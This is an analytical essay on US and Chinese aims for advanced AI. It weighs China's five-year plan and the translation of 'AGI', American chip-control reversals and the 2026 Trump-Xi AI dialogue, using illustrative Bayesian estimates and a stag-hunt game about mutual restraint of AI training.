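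Another weakness in Jamestown Foundation's case is that it finds AGI ambitions in a 2018 speech in which, it concedes, Xi didn't use the term, and in passages of the AI Plus plan about AI agents and scientific models. If naming AGI is evidence that leaders want it, omitting the term must be at least slight evidence that they don't. But Jamestown Foundation also said that AGI had become an explicit policy goal, and five months later the national five-year plan appeared to name it.

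### The five-year plan and the Chinese term for AGI

China's legislature adopted the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. He also finds its language strikingly similar to that of American AI policy. Chinese planners want to "win the strategic initiative", and the US government wants unchallenged technological dominance. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports a pledge to use "extraordinary measures", though it covers quantum technology and other fields as well as AI.

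In two passages of the 15th Five-Year Plan that bear directly on AGI, the planners promise "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" and "feasibility studies" for very large computing clusters, in Euclera's English translation. The whole of the next chapter covers the AI Plus programme. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

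Whether China's doctrine mentions AGI depends on how one translates *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial general intelligence". Johanna Costigan, writing for DigiChina, prefers "general-purpose AI", which might only need to handle many kinds of task, as chatbots already do.

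William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET think the dispute is a distraction. They told Kuo in *The Diplomat* that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

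This is good evidence about scientists but weaker about the officials who draft national plans. The *People's Daily* article gave the term a much more modest meaning. The state-run *Economic Daily* took a position in between, defining it as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* says that even individual Chinese companies often have no agreed definition. The drafters may therefore not have had a precise meaning in mind.

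Translators can also change the force of the sentence. The Chinese text quoted in a forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has a verb for "explore" but no word for "actively", which Euclera added. The addition matters because analysts are drawing conclusions about national strategy from half a sentence rather than a long chapter on AGI.

Costigan also points out that the government's annual work report, issued the same month, did not mention AGI. She infers that officials see AGI as a longer-term goal that researchers may pursue but that the country shouldn't stake its future on.

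### How two analysts can read the same sentence

Suppose two analysts, Dana and Erik, both start with a 20 per cent chance that China is racing, a 50 per cent chance that it is pursuing adoption and a 30 per cent chance that it is following. They then read the five-year plan's sentence about general AI.

Dana thinks it means human-level AI. She would expect a racing government to include such a sentence 80 per cent of the time, a following one 60 per cent and an adoption one only 20 per cent. Erik thinks it means general-purpose AI, which an adoption government would happily mention. He puts the figures at 60 per cent for adoption, 50 for following and 20 for racing, because he thinks a racing government would have written more than half a sentence. (All these numbers are invented.)

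| Hypothesis | Both start at | Dana's chance of seeing the sentence | Dana ends at | Erik's chance of seeing the sentence | Erik ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 20% | 80% | 36% | 20% | 8% |
| Adoption | 50% | 20% | 23% | 60% | 61% |
| Following | 30% | 60% | 41% | 50% | 31% |

Dana's 36 per cent for racing, for example, is 0.16 (0.20 × 0.80) divided by 0.44, the total for the three hypotheses.

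Suppose both analysts also think that a racing government would exploit a two-year American limit 90 per cent of the time, a following government 50 per cent and an adoption government 10 per cent. Before reading the plan, both put the chance of exploitation at 38 per cent. After reading it, Dana puts the chance at 55 per cent and Erik at 29 per cent, even though they started with the same beliefs and neither made an arithmetic mistake.

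More evidence won't necessarily bring Dana and Erik closer to agreement. Dana's odds of racing versus adoption are now 16 to 10 and Erik's are 4 to 30, so hers are twelve times as high. If they interpret the remaining evidence the same way, each new item will multiply both sets of odds by the same amount, and hers will still be twelve times as high. Their probabilities will end up similar only if that evidence is very strong. For example, if we set aside the "following" hypothesis, evidence 100 times as likely under adoption as under racing would put both of them below 2 per cent for racing.

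An official definition of the term could settle this dispute, but it would not show what a following government would do. Both analysts used 50 per cent for that, which is a guess. If the right figure could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent, Dana's estimate of exploitation ranges from 43 to 68 per cent and Erik's from 20 to 38. Dana's range is about as wide as the gap between her estimate and Erik's.

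### Xi and his security minister in 2026

Xi gave a rare public speech on AI in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He praised AI Plus, open-source models and international cooperation, and didn't mention AGI. But he asked how people can "get along with thinking machines", said that AI must always remain under human control, and called for better measures to "forestall loss of control".

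Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that the speech contained Xi's first known AI-specific warning about loss of control. She isn't sure he meant what AI safety researchers mean by the term, a system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu suggests that Chinese officials gave the safety of the underlying models little priority while those models lagged, and became more attentive as the models approached the frontier. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. VandeHei's claim, two months after the speech, that China doesn't get worked up about rogue AI seems too strong.

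A speech about control that omits AGI is perhaps one and a half times as likely from a government focused on adopting AI or following others as from one that is racing. The ratio should not be higher, because Xi was speaking to foreign guests, and a racing government would have had good reason to reassure them.

In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on the dangers of AI. He called AI a strategic battleground among major powers and warned that hostile forces were using it to spread political rumours (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). He also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities (Martin, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, 2026). Chen wanted new laws and a national platform to monitor AI risks,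 but he also wanted more research on chips and software, so he was not asking for a slowdown. A security minister would probably give such warnings whichever of the three hypotheses is true.

### Institutes, money and chips

The best evidence that the state wants AGI comes from its research institutes. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a CSET study (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), describes two large state-funded groups working on AGI. One is led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' automation institute. The other includes the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), founded in 2020, and Peking University. In Wuhan, the two groups are bringing AI into factories and public services and building a "social simulator" that models how large numbers of people interact. They hope that AI systems will develop into AGI by learning from this activity, and that officials will use the simulator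 to manage the city.

CSET researchers treat AGI as a Chinese national goal. Institutes devoted to AGI are perhaps twice as likely to exist if China is racing to build it as they are if China is focused on AI adoption. The ratio isn't higher because a government that funds research widely would probably fund some AGI work anyway. These institutes also rely less on enormous training runs than American companies do. BIGAI's motto, for example, is "small data, big tasks". If its approach worked, foreign analysts who track China's progress by counting chips might not anticipate it.

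Evidence on money and chips counts against the idea that China was racing to build advanced AI, at least up to early 2025. ChinaTalk's sceptic notes that the Bank of China had promised 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year, but spread it across chips, robotics, new materials and much else. Alibaba planned to invest about $17.5 billion a year in computing and AI, while Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024. In September 2026, VandeHei still put Chinese investment at a fraction of America's and Chinese models about half a year behind American ones.

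A government that can't buy enough chips will build few large clusters however much it wants AGI. The believer in ChinaTalk's debate makes this point and blames American export controls for the shortage. The sceptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small and often underused data centres. Kendra Schaefer, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, likewise writes for DigiChina that local governments rushed to build data centres with little regard for demand, and that the five-year plan is an attempt to pool what they built. A government racing to AGI would probably have concentrated its chips sooner, so the scattering is perhaps two or three times as likely if China's aim is adoption as it is if China is racing.

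The promised studies of whether to build very large clusters are what one would expect from a government that wants to be able to race later. A government in a hurry would be building the clusters by 2026, and one that cared only about adoption would have less need of them. China's electricity supply also makes a later race easier. VandeHei cites an estimate that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over five years. But China would want that electricity in any case, so the new power stations are weak evidence about its AI plans.

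Chinese companies are much more open about wanting AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said "Our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's ultimate goal. Such statements are weak evidence about the government's aims, because the government does not set every company's research agenda. Song-Chun Zhu, BIGAI's director, said in an interview quoted by Geopolitechs that most company people who talk about AGI do so to raise funds and attract attention. But Zhu was promoting his own institute's AGI agent at the time, a simulated child called Tong Tong, so he isn't a neutral judge.

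### The accusation that China copies American models

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported that month. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common and isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique when they met American officials in July.

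USCC's *China Bulletin April 2 2026* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, mentions earlier accusations of the same kind against Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai. It adds that Chinese leaders had pressed companies to use Chinese chips but had not put the same pressure on them over how they train models. The government may therefore be tolerating the practice without having planned it.

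Copying best fits the view that China aims to follow, since it lets a country stay close behind at low cost. But a company short of chips would be tempted to copy regardless of what its government wanted, so copying is perhaps only one and a half times as likely if China aims to follow as under either alternative.

Distillation may matter more for what China could do than for what it intends. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, an American limit on training would soon leave Chinese companies with no stronger models to copy, so they would find the limit harder to exploit than the current six-month gap suggests.

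### What did American intelligence agencies conclude?

In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told Congress that China "aims to displace the US as the global AI leader by 2030". She presented this as the collective assessment of the American intelligence agencies (Gabbard 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*).

She did not define "leader". VandeHei reports that five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, are Chinese, and that more than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China. China may already lead in the use of robots and cheap models while trailing in the most capable models. The text prepared for the Senate a day earlier, in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), mentions that China might "completely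 overtake" the United States, but doesn't say in what.

Gabbard also gave no probability or level of confidence, and she didn't say whether the aim includes AGI, what China would sacrifice for it or what it would do with a lead. Her statement on Taiwan was more informative because the agencies distinguished China's effort to become able to seize the island from its likely preference for taking it peacefully, which they didn't do for AI.

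The 2030 date matches the goal the State Council set in 2017, so a careful reader could have reached much the same judgment from published documents. The agencies may also have secret evidence. But as Gabbard worded it, the judgment is about equally likely to be true whether China's aim is racing, adoption or following, so Dana and Erik could both accept it without changing their estimates.

### Do Chinese institutions agree, and can Xi settle the matter?

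Chinese officials and experts want different things from AI. The industry ministry treats AGI as one future industry among several. In 2023 the internet regulator made Baidu wait months before releasing its chatbot to the public. The armed forces want AI for what Janes, a defence publisher, calls "intelligentised" warfare. This involves autonomous vehicles and networked information, and doesn't obviously require AGI.

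Senior figures in China also seem to differ on how urgent AGI is. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier who leads the Party's science and technology commission, has said that China won't "engage in unrestrained international competition". Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in February 2025 that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI" and called AI a commanding height in competition between great powers. Baidu's chief executive has said that today's best AI is far from AGI. Opinion can change quickly. ChinaTalk, quoted by Rinehart, observed that some delegates to the annual legislative meeting in 2023 cheered for an AGI "moonshot", while a year later most saw AGI as a distant goal.

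This is good evidence of different priorities, but it doesn't show that any ministry has argued for a race and lost. Some of the differences reflect each body's job.

Xi's authority ought to make these divisions less important. If he can overrule both the security ministry and the industry ministry, an outsider may not need to know which is winning. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor writing for DigiChina, says that China's hierarchy can align laws, permits and local experiments quickly once leaders decide that a sector is strategic. That makes it easier to predict that officials will act on a decision, though the surplus data centres show that control is imperfect.

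A decision to race for AGI may be harder to predict when it depends on one person. Under Xi, officials courted Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2013. Regulators later cracked down on his company and much of the technology industry, and by early 2025 Xi was meeting technology executives again to show that the state supported them. If Xi became convinced that AGI was close, he could order a race without a long public debate that would alert foreign governments. His public statements don't show how close he thinks it is.

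### Which Chinese aims look stable?

Several aims have lasted from the 2017 plan to the speeches of 2026. China's leaders want the country to be among the leading AI powers by about 2030. They want AI to be used throughout the economy and to remain under the Party's control, and they want to depend less on foreign chips and software. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, names self-reliance and diffusion as the planners' main bets. An analyst could reasonably put the chance that all these aims will last another two years above 90 per cent, because they are broad enough to survive many policy changes.

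Of the three hypotheses, racing fits the evidence up to the end of 2026 least well. Rinehart and The Wire China's September 2025 article *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* were right to doubt that the government had committed to a race. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* similarly finds that the five-year plan prioritizes deployment. But this doesn't mean AGI is unimportant to Beijing, since the Jamestown Foundation and CSET have shown that parts of the Chinese state have pursued it for years.

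Adoption is much harder to tell from following, because a government keeping its options open behaves much like one that has no wish to race, until it decides to race. Beijing doesn't appear to have settled how much it would give up for AGI or whether to concentrate its chips. It may also be reconsidering how freely companies can share their best models, since Arcesati notes reports of possible restrictions. None of the plans and speeches from 2017 to 2026 addresses what China would do if the United States held back.

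ChinaTalk suggests watching for a radical centralisation of resources together with a change of tone. Either could have an innocent explanation, but a government that had decided to race would be much more likely to show both than one that had not. Analysts could look for orders to move chips from scattered data centres into one cluster, construction of projects for which the five-year plan promised only feasibility studies, and mention of AGI in the next annual work report.

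## Has the United States had a stable aim for advanced AI?

An analyst in Beijing estimating American intentions has plenty of evidence. The US government publishes its chip rules in full, and officials, company leaders and members of Congress argue about AI in public. It is harder to judge which of their positions will last. The test question for this analyst is whether the United States would exploit a two-year Chinese limit on advanced AI training.

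### What Washington kept and what it reversed

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The first big chip controls followed three weeks later. The table lists the main decisions since then. It marks a decision as a reversal if Washington dropped a restriction it had imposed or brought back a kind of restriction it had dropped.

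| Date | Decision | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them | No |
| October 2023 | It extends the restrictions to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to stay under the 2022 limits | No |
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers of the most powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government | No |
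| January 2025 | In its last week, the Biden administration issues a rule on chip exports to the whole world, with caps for most countries | No |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the 2023 order on his first day in office | Yes |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department withdraws the worldwide rule two days before companies have to comply | Yes |
| July 2025 | Washington promises licences for the H20 chip, three months after restricting it | Yes |
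| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip | Yes |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts Chinese companies' remote use of American chips and requires licences for sales to more countries | Yes |

Biden and Trump both wanted the United States to lead in AI. Biden's order paired leadership with safety rules. Three days after revoking it, Trump signed another order, whose stated policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His administration called its July 2025 action plan *Winning the Race*. In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

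The means changed much more, partly because the same goal can justify opposite policies. Refusing to sell chips to China slows its laboratories, but Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued in July 2025 that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. That same month, the action plan called for stricter enforcement of chip controls while the government was promising to allow H20 sales to China.

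The goal looks constant only if we describe it broadly. An analyst who took Sullivan's phrase literally would have expected Washington never to sell China a chip as good as the H200. In July 2025 Lutnick still said that China would get only America's fourth-best chip. The H200 decision is consistent with a goal of "leadership" because the word doesn't specify how large the lead should be or in what.

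The November 2026 rule shows how hard it can be to foresee the timing of a change. It requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those data centres are. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the rule restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) explains that Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced chips abroad that they could not buy. That gap was well known, so a forecaster might have expected Washington to close it eventually. But the rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with someone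 suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence, which nobody could have predicted from American doctrine. Huang disputes the suspicion, and Nvidia reinstated him a week after the rule came out.

### Who decides how fast American AI advances?

American companies build the most advanced systems and set their own training schedules. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

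In November, Amodei set out a detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Laboratories would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside them. The government could block risky training. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would be shaping regulation to serve themselves.

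Amodei and Sacks disagree about how the United States should stay ahead safely. Amodei opposes a general pause, has long argued for keeping advanced chips from China, and proposes a wait far shorter than the two-year limit in the test question. An American government could adopt his whole plan without giving up the goal of leading, so an analyst in Beijing could easily overestimate how deep the disagreement is.

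The plan does suggest limits on what Washington can promise. If the government needs a new law to block risky training, it may not be able to guarantee today that American companies would match a Chinese limit, even if the president sincerely intended to match it.

Company leaders' intentions don't settle the question either, because each leader watches the others. Suppose four companies would each be 80 per cent likely to hold back if asked. If they decided independently, the chance that all four held back would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. In practice their choices would be linked, because each would be more willing to wait if it could see the others waiting, and one defection might quickly lead the rest to resume racing. The analyst therefore needs to estimate whether anyone could enforce a limit, which matters more here than what any one chief executive wants.

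The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 added another complication by giving the Democrats control of Congress from January 2027. The new Congress can hold hearings on chip smuggling and pass AI laws, but Trump can veto those laws, and his administration still writes the export rules. By early December the election had mainly changed expectations. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight as background to the November chip rule, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed shifting politics in Washington as a threat to better relations with China.

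Trump's officials also differ. Bessent, who negotiated with Beijing over AI incidents, had voiced differences with Lutnick over chip restrictions. After the November summit he played them down and said that everyone was "committed to following President Trump's instructions". If so, the analyst can pay less attention to the departments but has to predict Trump's instructions.

### The September 2026 summit

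Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability", a phrase the two governments defined differently. They also planned a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods". CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* judged that this left AI and advanced chips "outside the room". American signals around the meeting were mixed. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI.

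But four months later, on 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that they discussed AI as well as trade. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The talks revived an earlier idea, since American and Chinese officials had met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden.

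Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Hours before his main meeting with Xi on the 24th, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added that China held the same position, and that the American guardrail was the Department of Justice.

Trump and Xi talked for about 90 minutes in the Oval Office. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's account, in which Xi said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" and work together to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. In the same account, Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning, so this is Beijing's version of Trump's remarks,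 and it sounds more cooperative than his post.

Trump may still have been partly right about China's position. In the quoted remarks, Xi asked for dialogue and human control but didn't propose a binding limit on training.

The governments announced the results separately. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

| Point | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
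|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of "SI" | Risks and benefits of "AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese government used only "AI" in its own text, as did *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by the state news agency Xinhua.

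This difference is less important than it looks, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not for AI that far exceeds people. He adopted it because he disliked the word "artificial". A Chinese analyst who took the dialogue's name as evidence that Washington was planning for superintelligence would make the same kind of mistake as an American who reads too much into the Chinese term for AGI.

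A more serious gap, left by both sides, is that the White House did not define an incident or explain what each government would have to tell the other. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American negotiators had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security before the summit. Even under that proposal, each government would decide whether its own accident was serious enough to report.

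Kratsios also set a limit on the talks, writing that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejecting any "globalist scheme of control". Trump had likewise told the United Nations that week that the United States would encourage the technology and reject any global mechanism to control it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) concluded that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

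The summit is good evidence that Washington will talk to Beijing about accidents. It is weaker evidence that Washington won't accept a joint limit on training, because Trump and Kratsios were rejecting global control and nobody had offered them a two-country limit with inspections.

### What happened to the exchange due in November?

On 10 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later the public statements still left out who would staff the incident channel and what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

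Trump and Xi had a friendly one-hour meeting on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi had met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power. Trump told him that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem. That assurance covers only the time both men are in office, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

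In Shenzhen, Trump promised to block "globalist regulation" of AI but also said that "we have to watch it, we have to be careful" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit*, 2026). Xi again called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

The main result was an understanding about weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. At one point he spoke of "any military decisions" and at another of major military operations, which would be a much narrower promise. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so human involvement is one of the few means that survived the change of president. BigGo Finance's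 *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described a broader agreement on AI safety, but BigGo Finance is a news aggregator and Bessent's account is better evidence.

It isn't clear whether officials also held the separate exchange due in November. Bessent's comments after the trip, as reported by Reuters, did not mention one. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion column in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the exchange as scheduled for that month. Either government could count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, but the public record contains no agreed testing methods and no definition of an incident. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

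### How do Chinese officials and scholars read American aims?

In March 2023, five months after the first chip controls, Xi said that Western countries led by the United States were practising "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. On this view, the United States has a steady, hostile goal, and the chip rules are one way of pursuing it.

Chinese official texts from late 2026 are milder. When a reporter asked on 16 November about an AI supply chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine other countries, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or build closed, exclusive circles (曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). She did not name the United States but, given the question, almost certainly meant it.

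A similar complaint appears in *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary that the state news site China Economic Net (中国经济网) published a week after Xi's visit to Washington. The writer warns that technology barriers raise the cost of innovation and urges both countries to abandon zero-sum thinking, advice that makes sense only if American policy can change. The writer also expects the dialogue to reduce misjudgment between the two countries.

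In its assessment of the May summit, Fudan University's centre for AI governance noted that strategic competition in technology was intensifying but called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising" (Fudan University, 2026). In the Caixin column, Gilad Abiri wanted the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, but he wrote that an idea already adopted as American policy was an obstacle.

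These texts are imperfect evidence of what Beijing believes. Officials wrote or approved several of them around summits, when China wanted good relations, and Xi's intelligence services may tell him something harsher. None of the texts gives a probability, so nobody can score their accuracy later.

American conduct doesn't clearly favour either reading. Washington has kept its best chips from China since 2022, as a government bent on containment would. Approving the H200 fits that aim less well, unless the government wanted to make Chinese developers dependent on American technology, as Lutnick said of weaker chips. Bessent has noticed few Chinese orders for the H200, which he links to China's efforts to build its own chips. Chinese buyers may also doubt that an approval from Trump will last.

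### How often has Washington reversed a major position?

The table of American decisions lists five reversals between October 2022 and December 2026, or about 1.2 a year. If reversals happen at random but at a steady average rate, the chance of seeing none in two years is e^(−1.2 × 2), or about 9 per cent. An analyst should therefore be about 91 per cent confident that Washington will reverse something important before December 2028.

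A more useful forecast concerns a particular policy. The reversals fall into three areas:

- which chips China may buy (two reversals);
- which chips other countries may buy or host (two);
- what American developers must report to the government (one).

Three areas over 4.2 years give about 12.5 policy-years, which works out to 0.4 reversals a year in each area. At that rate, the chance that a given policy reverses at least once in two years is 1 − e^(−0.4 × 2), or about 55 per cent.

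Five events are too few for such a precise figure. If the calculation's assumptions are right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.13 to 0.93 reversals a year, so the chance of at least one reversal in two years could be from 23 to 85 per cent.

The result also depends on what counts as a reversal. If the H20 and H200 decisions count as one loosening, and the November 2026 rule as a new control rather than a reversal, three reversals remain and the two-year chance is 38 per cent. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce, Washington suspended for a year a recent rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Counting that suspension as a sixth reversal raises the chance to 62 per cent.

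The rate probably wasn't steady either. All five reversals came on or after 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, and none in the 27 months before. If each had been equally likely to come at any time in the period, the chance of all five coming under Trump would have been about 2 per cent. Based only on the record since his inauguration, the chance of a reversal in a given area within two years is about 83 per cent. This is probably the better starting point because the next two years fall entirely within the same presidency, although the new Congress may make it harder or easier for Trump to change course.

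A reversal rate doesn't show whether restrictions will be loosened or tightened. Four of the five reversals loosened them and one tightened them. More importantly, none of the five policies was a limit on American training or a promise to China that inspectors could check. The policies resemble such a promise only loosely, so the 55 or 83 per cent is a weak basis for estimating the chance that Washington would break one.

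The United States did not reverse its goal of leadership in the same period, but this alone is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. Even a goal with a 50 per cent chance of changing every two years would have a 23 per cent chance of staying the same for 4.2 years. Better evidence is that the goal survived a change of party in the White House, and that neither Amodei nor Sacks has proposed letting China take the lead in the argument over pacing AI. On those grounds, an analyst could reasonably put the chance that the goal lasts another two years above 90 per cent.

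### Is Washington harder to predict than Beijing?

The broad aims of the two governments are about equally predictable. Since 2017, China has wanted to be among the leading AI powers by 2030, and since 2022 the United States has consistently wanted to stay ahead. Both aims are loose enough to stay the same through many changes in policy.

The policies the United States uses to pursue its aims look less stable. China's planners have added to their programmes for spreading AI through the economy and have not publicly cancelled any on the scale of Washington's reversals. But China looks steadier partly because Beijing hides more of its arguments. Chinese officials also cracked down on technology companies and then courted them again, which would count as a reversal in Washington.

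The two governments are also hard to predict for different reasons. Much of what an American analyst wants to know about China, such as how close Xi thinks AGI is, may be a secret. A Beijing analyst can read many of the American arguments in the newspapers, but the next president's policy and whether Congress will pass a law on training are mysteries in Nye's sense, which more spying could not resolve because nobody has decided them yet.

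Neither record is enough to answer the test question. American companies are already training as fast as they can afford to. If China adopted a limit and these companies carried on at the same pace, the American lead would probably grow without anyone exploiting Chinese restraint in the sense used here. The public record suggests that Washington is unlikely to match a Chinese limit. It is much weaker evidence about whether Washington would deliberately speed up, because no American official has had to respond to a Chinese limit.

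## What if the rival's choice depends on what it expects from us?

Neither Washington nor Beijing has ever had to respond to a limit on the other's AI training, so it is possible that neither has decided how it would. This is the best argument for the deep-uncertainty view. A spy may find a hidden plan, and historians can count how often governments change their plans. But if each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, there may be no settled plan to find, even in its leaders' minds. This can be true even when neither side has hidden preferences.

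### A game in which nobody hides anything

Two governments each decide whether to restrain their most advanced AI training for two years or to race. They choose at the same time, and each knows exactly how much the other values every outcome.

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We restrain | 4 each | 0 for us, 3 for the rival |
| We race | 3 for us, 0 for the rival | 2 each |

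Both governments are of the restrained type, since each prefers mutual restraint to leading alone. But neither wants to be the only one holding back. If we think the rival will choose restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* to us. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing only if *p* is two thirds or more, and the rival faces the same calculation about us.

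If both governments expect restraint, both hold back, and one that switched to racing would get 3 instead of 4. If both expect a race, both race, and one that held back alone would get 0 instead of 2. Each outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. Even a spy who learned all of the rival's preferences could not tell from them which outcome to expect, because the payoffs in the table above fit both.

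The spy might do better to steal the rival's current estimate of us. But that estimate could change as soon as we announced a policy, or the rival's leaders might be waiting for the announcement before forming an estimate at all.

Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. How confident each side must be that the other will cooperate depends on the payoffs. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* gives an example in which each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. With these payoffs, each side needs to think the other is at least 50% likely to cooperate.

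### How a pessimistic estimate can make itself true

American analysts report a 60 per cent chance that Beijing will show restraint. With the payoffs above, Washington can expect 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races. Beijing sees the new data centres, stops expecting restraint from Washington and races too, so each side gets 2.

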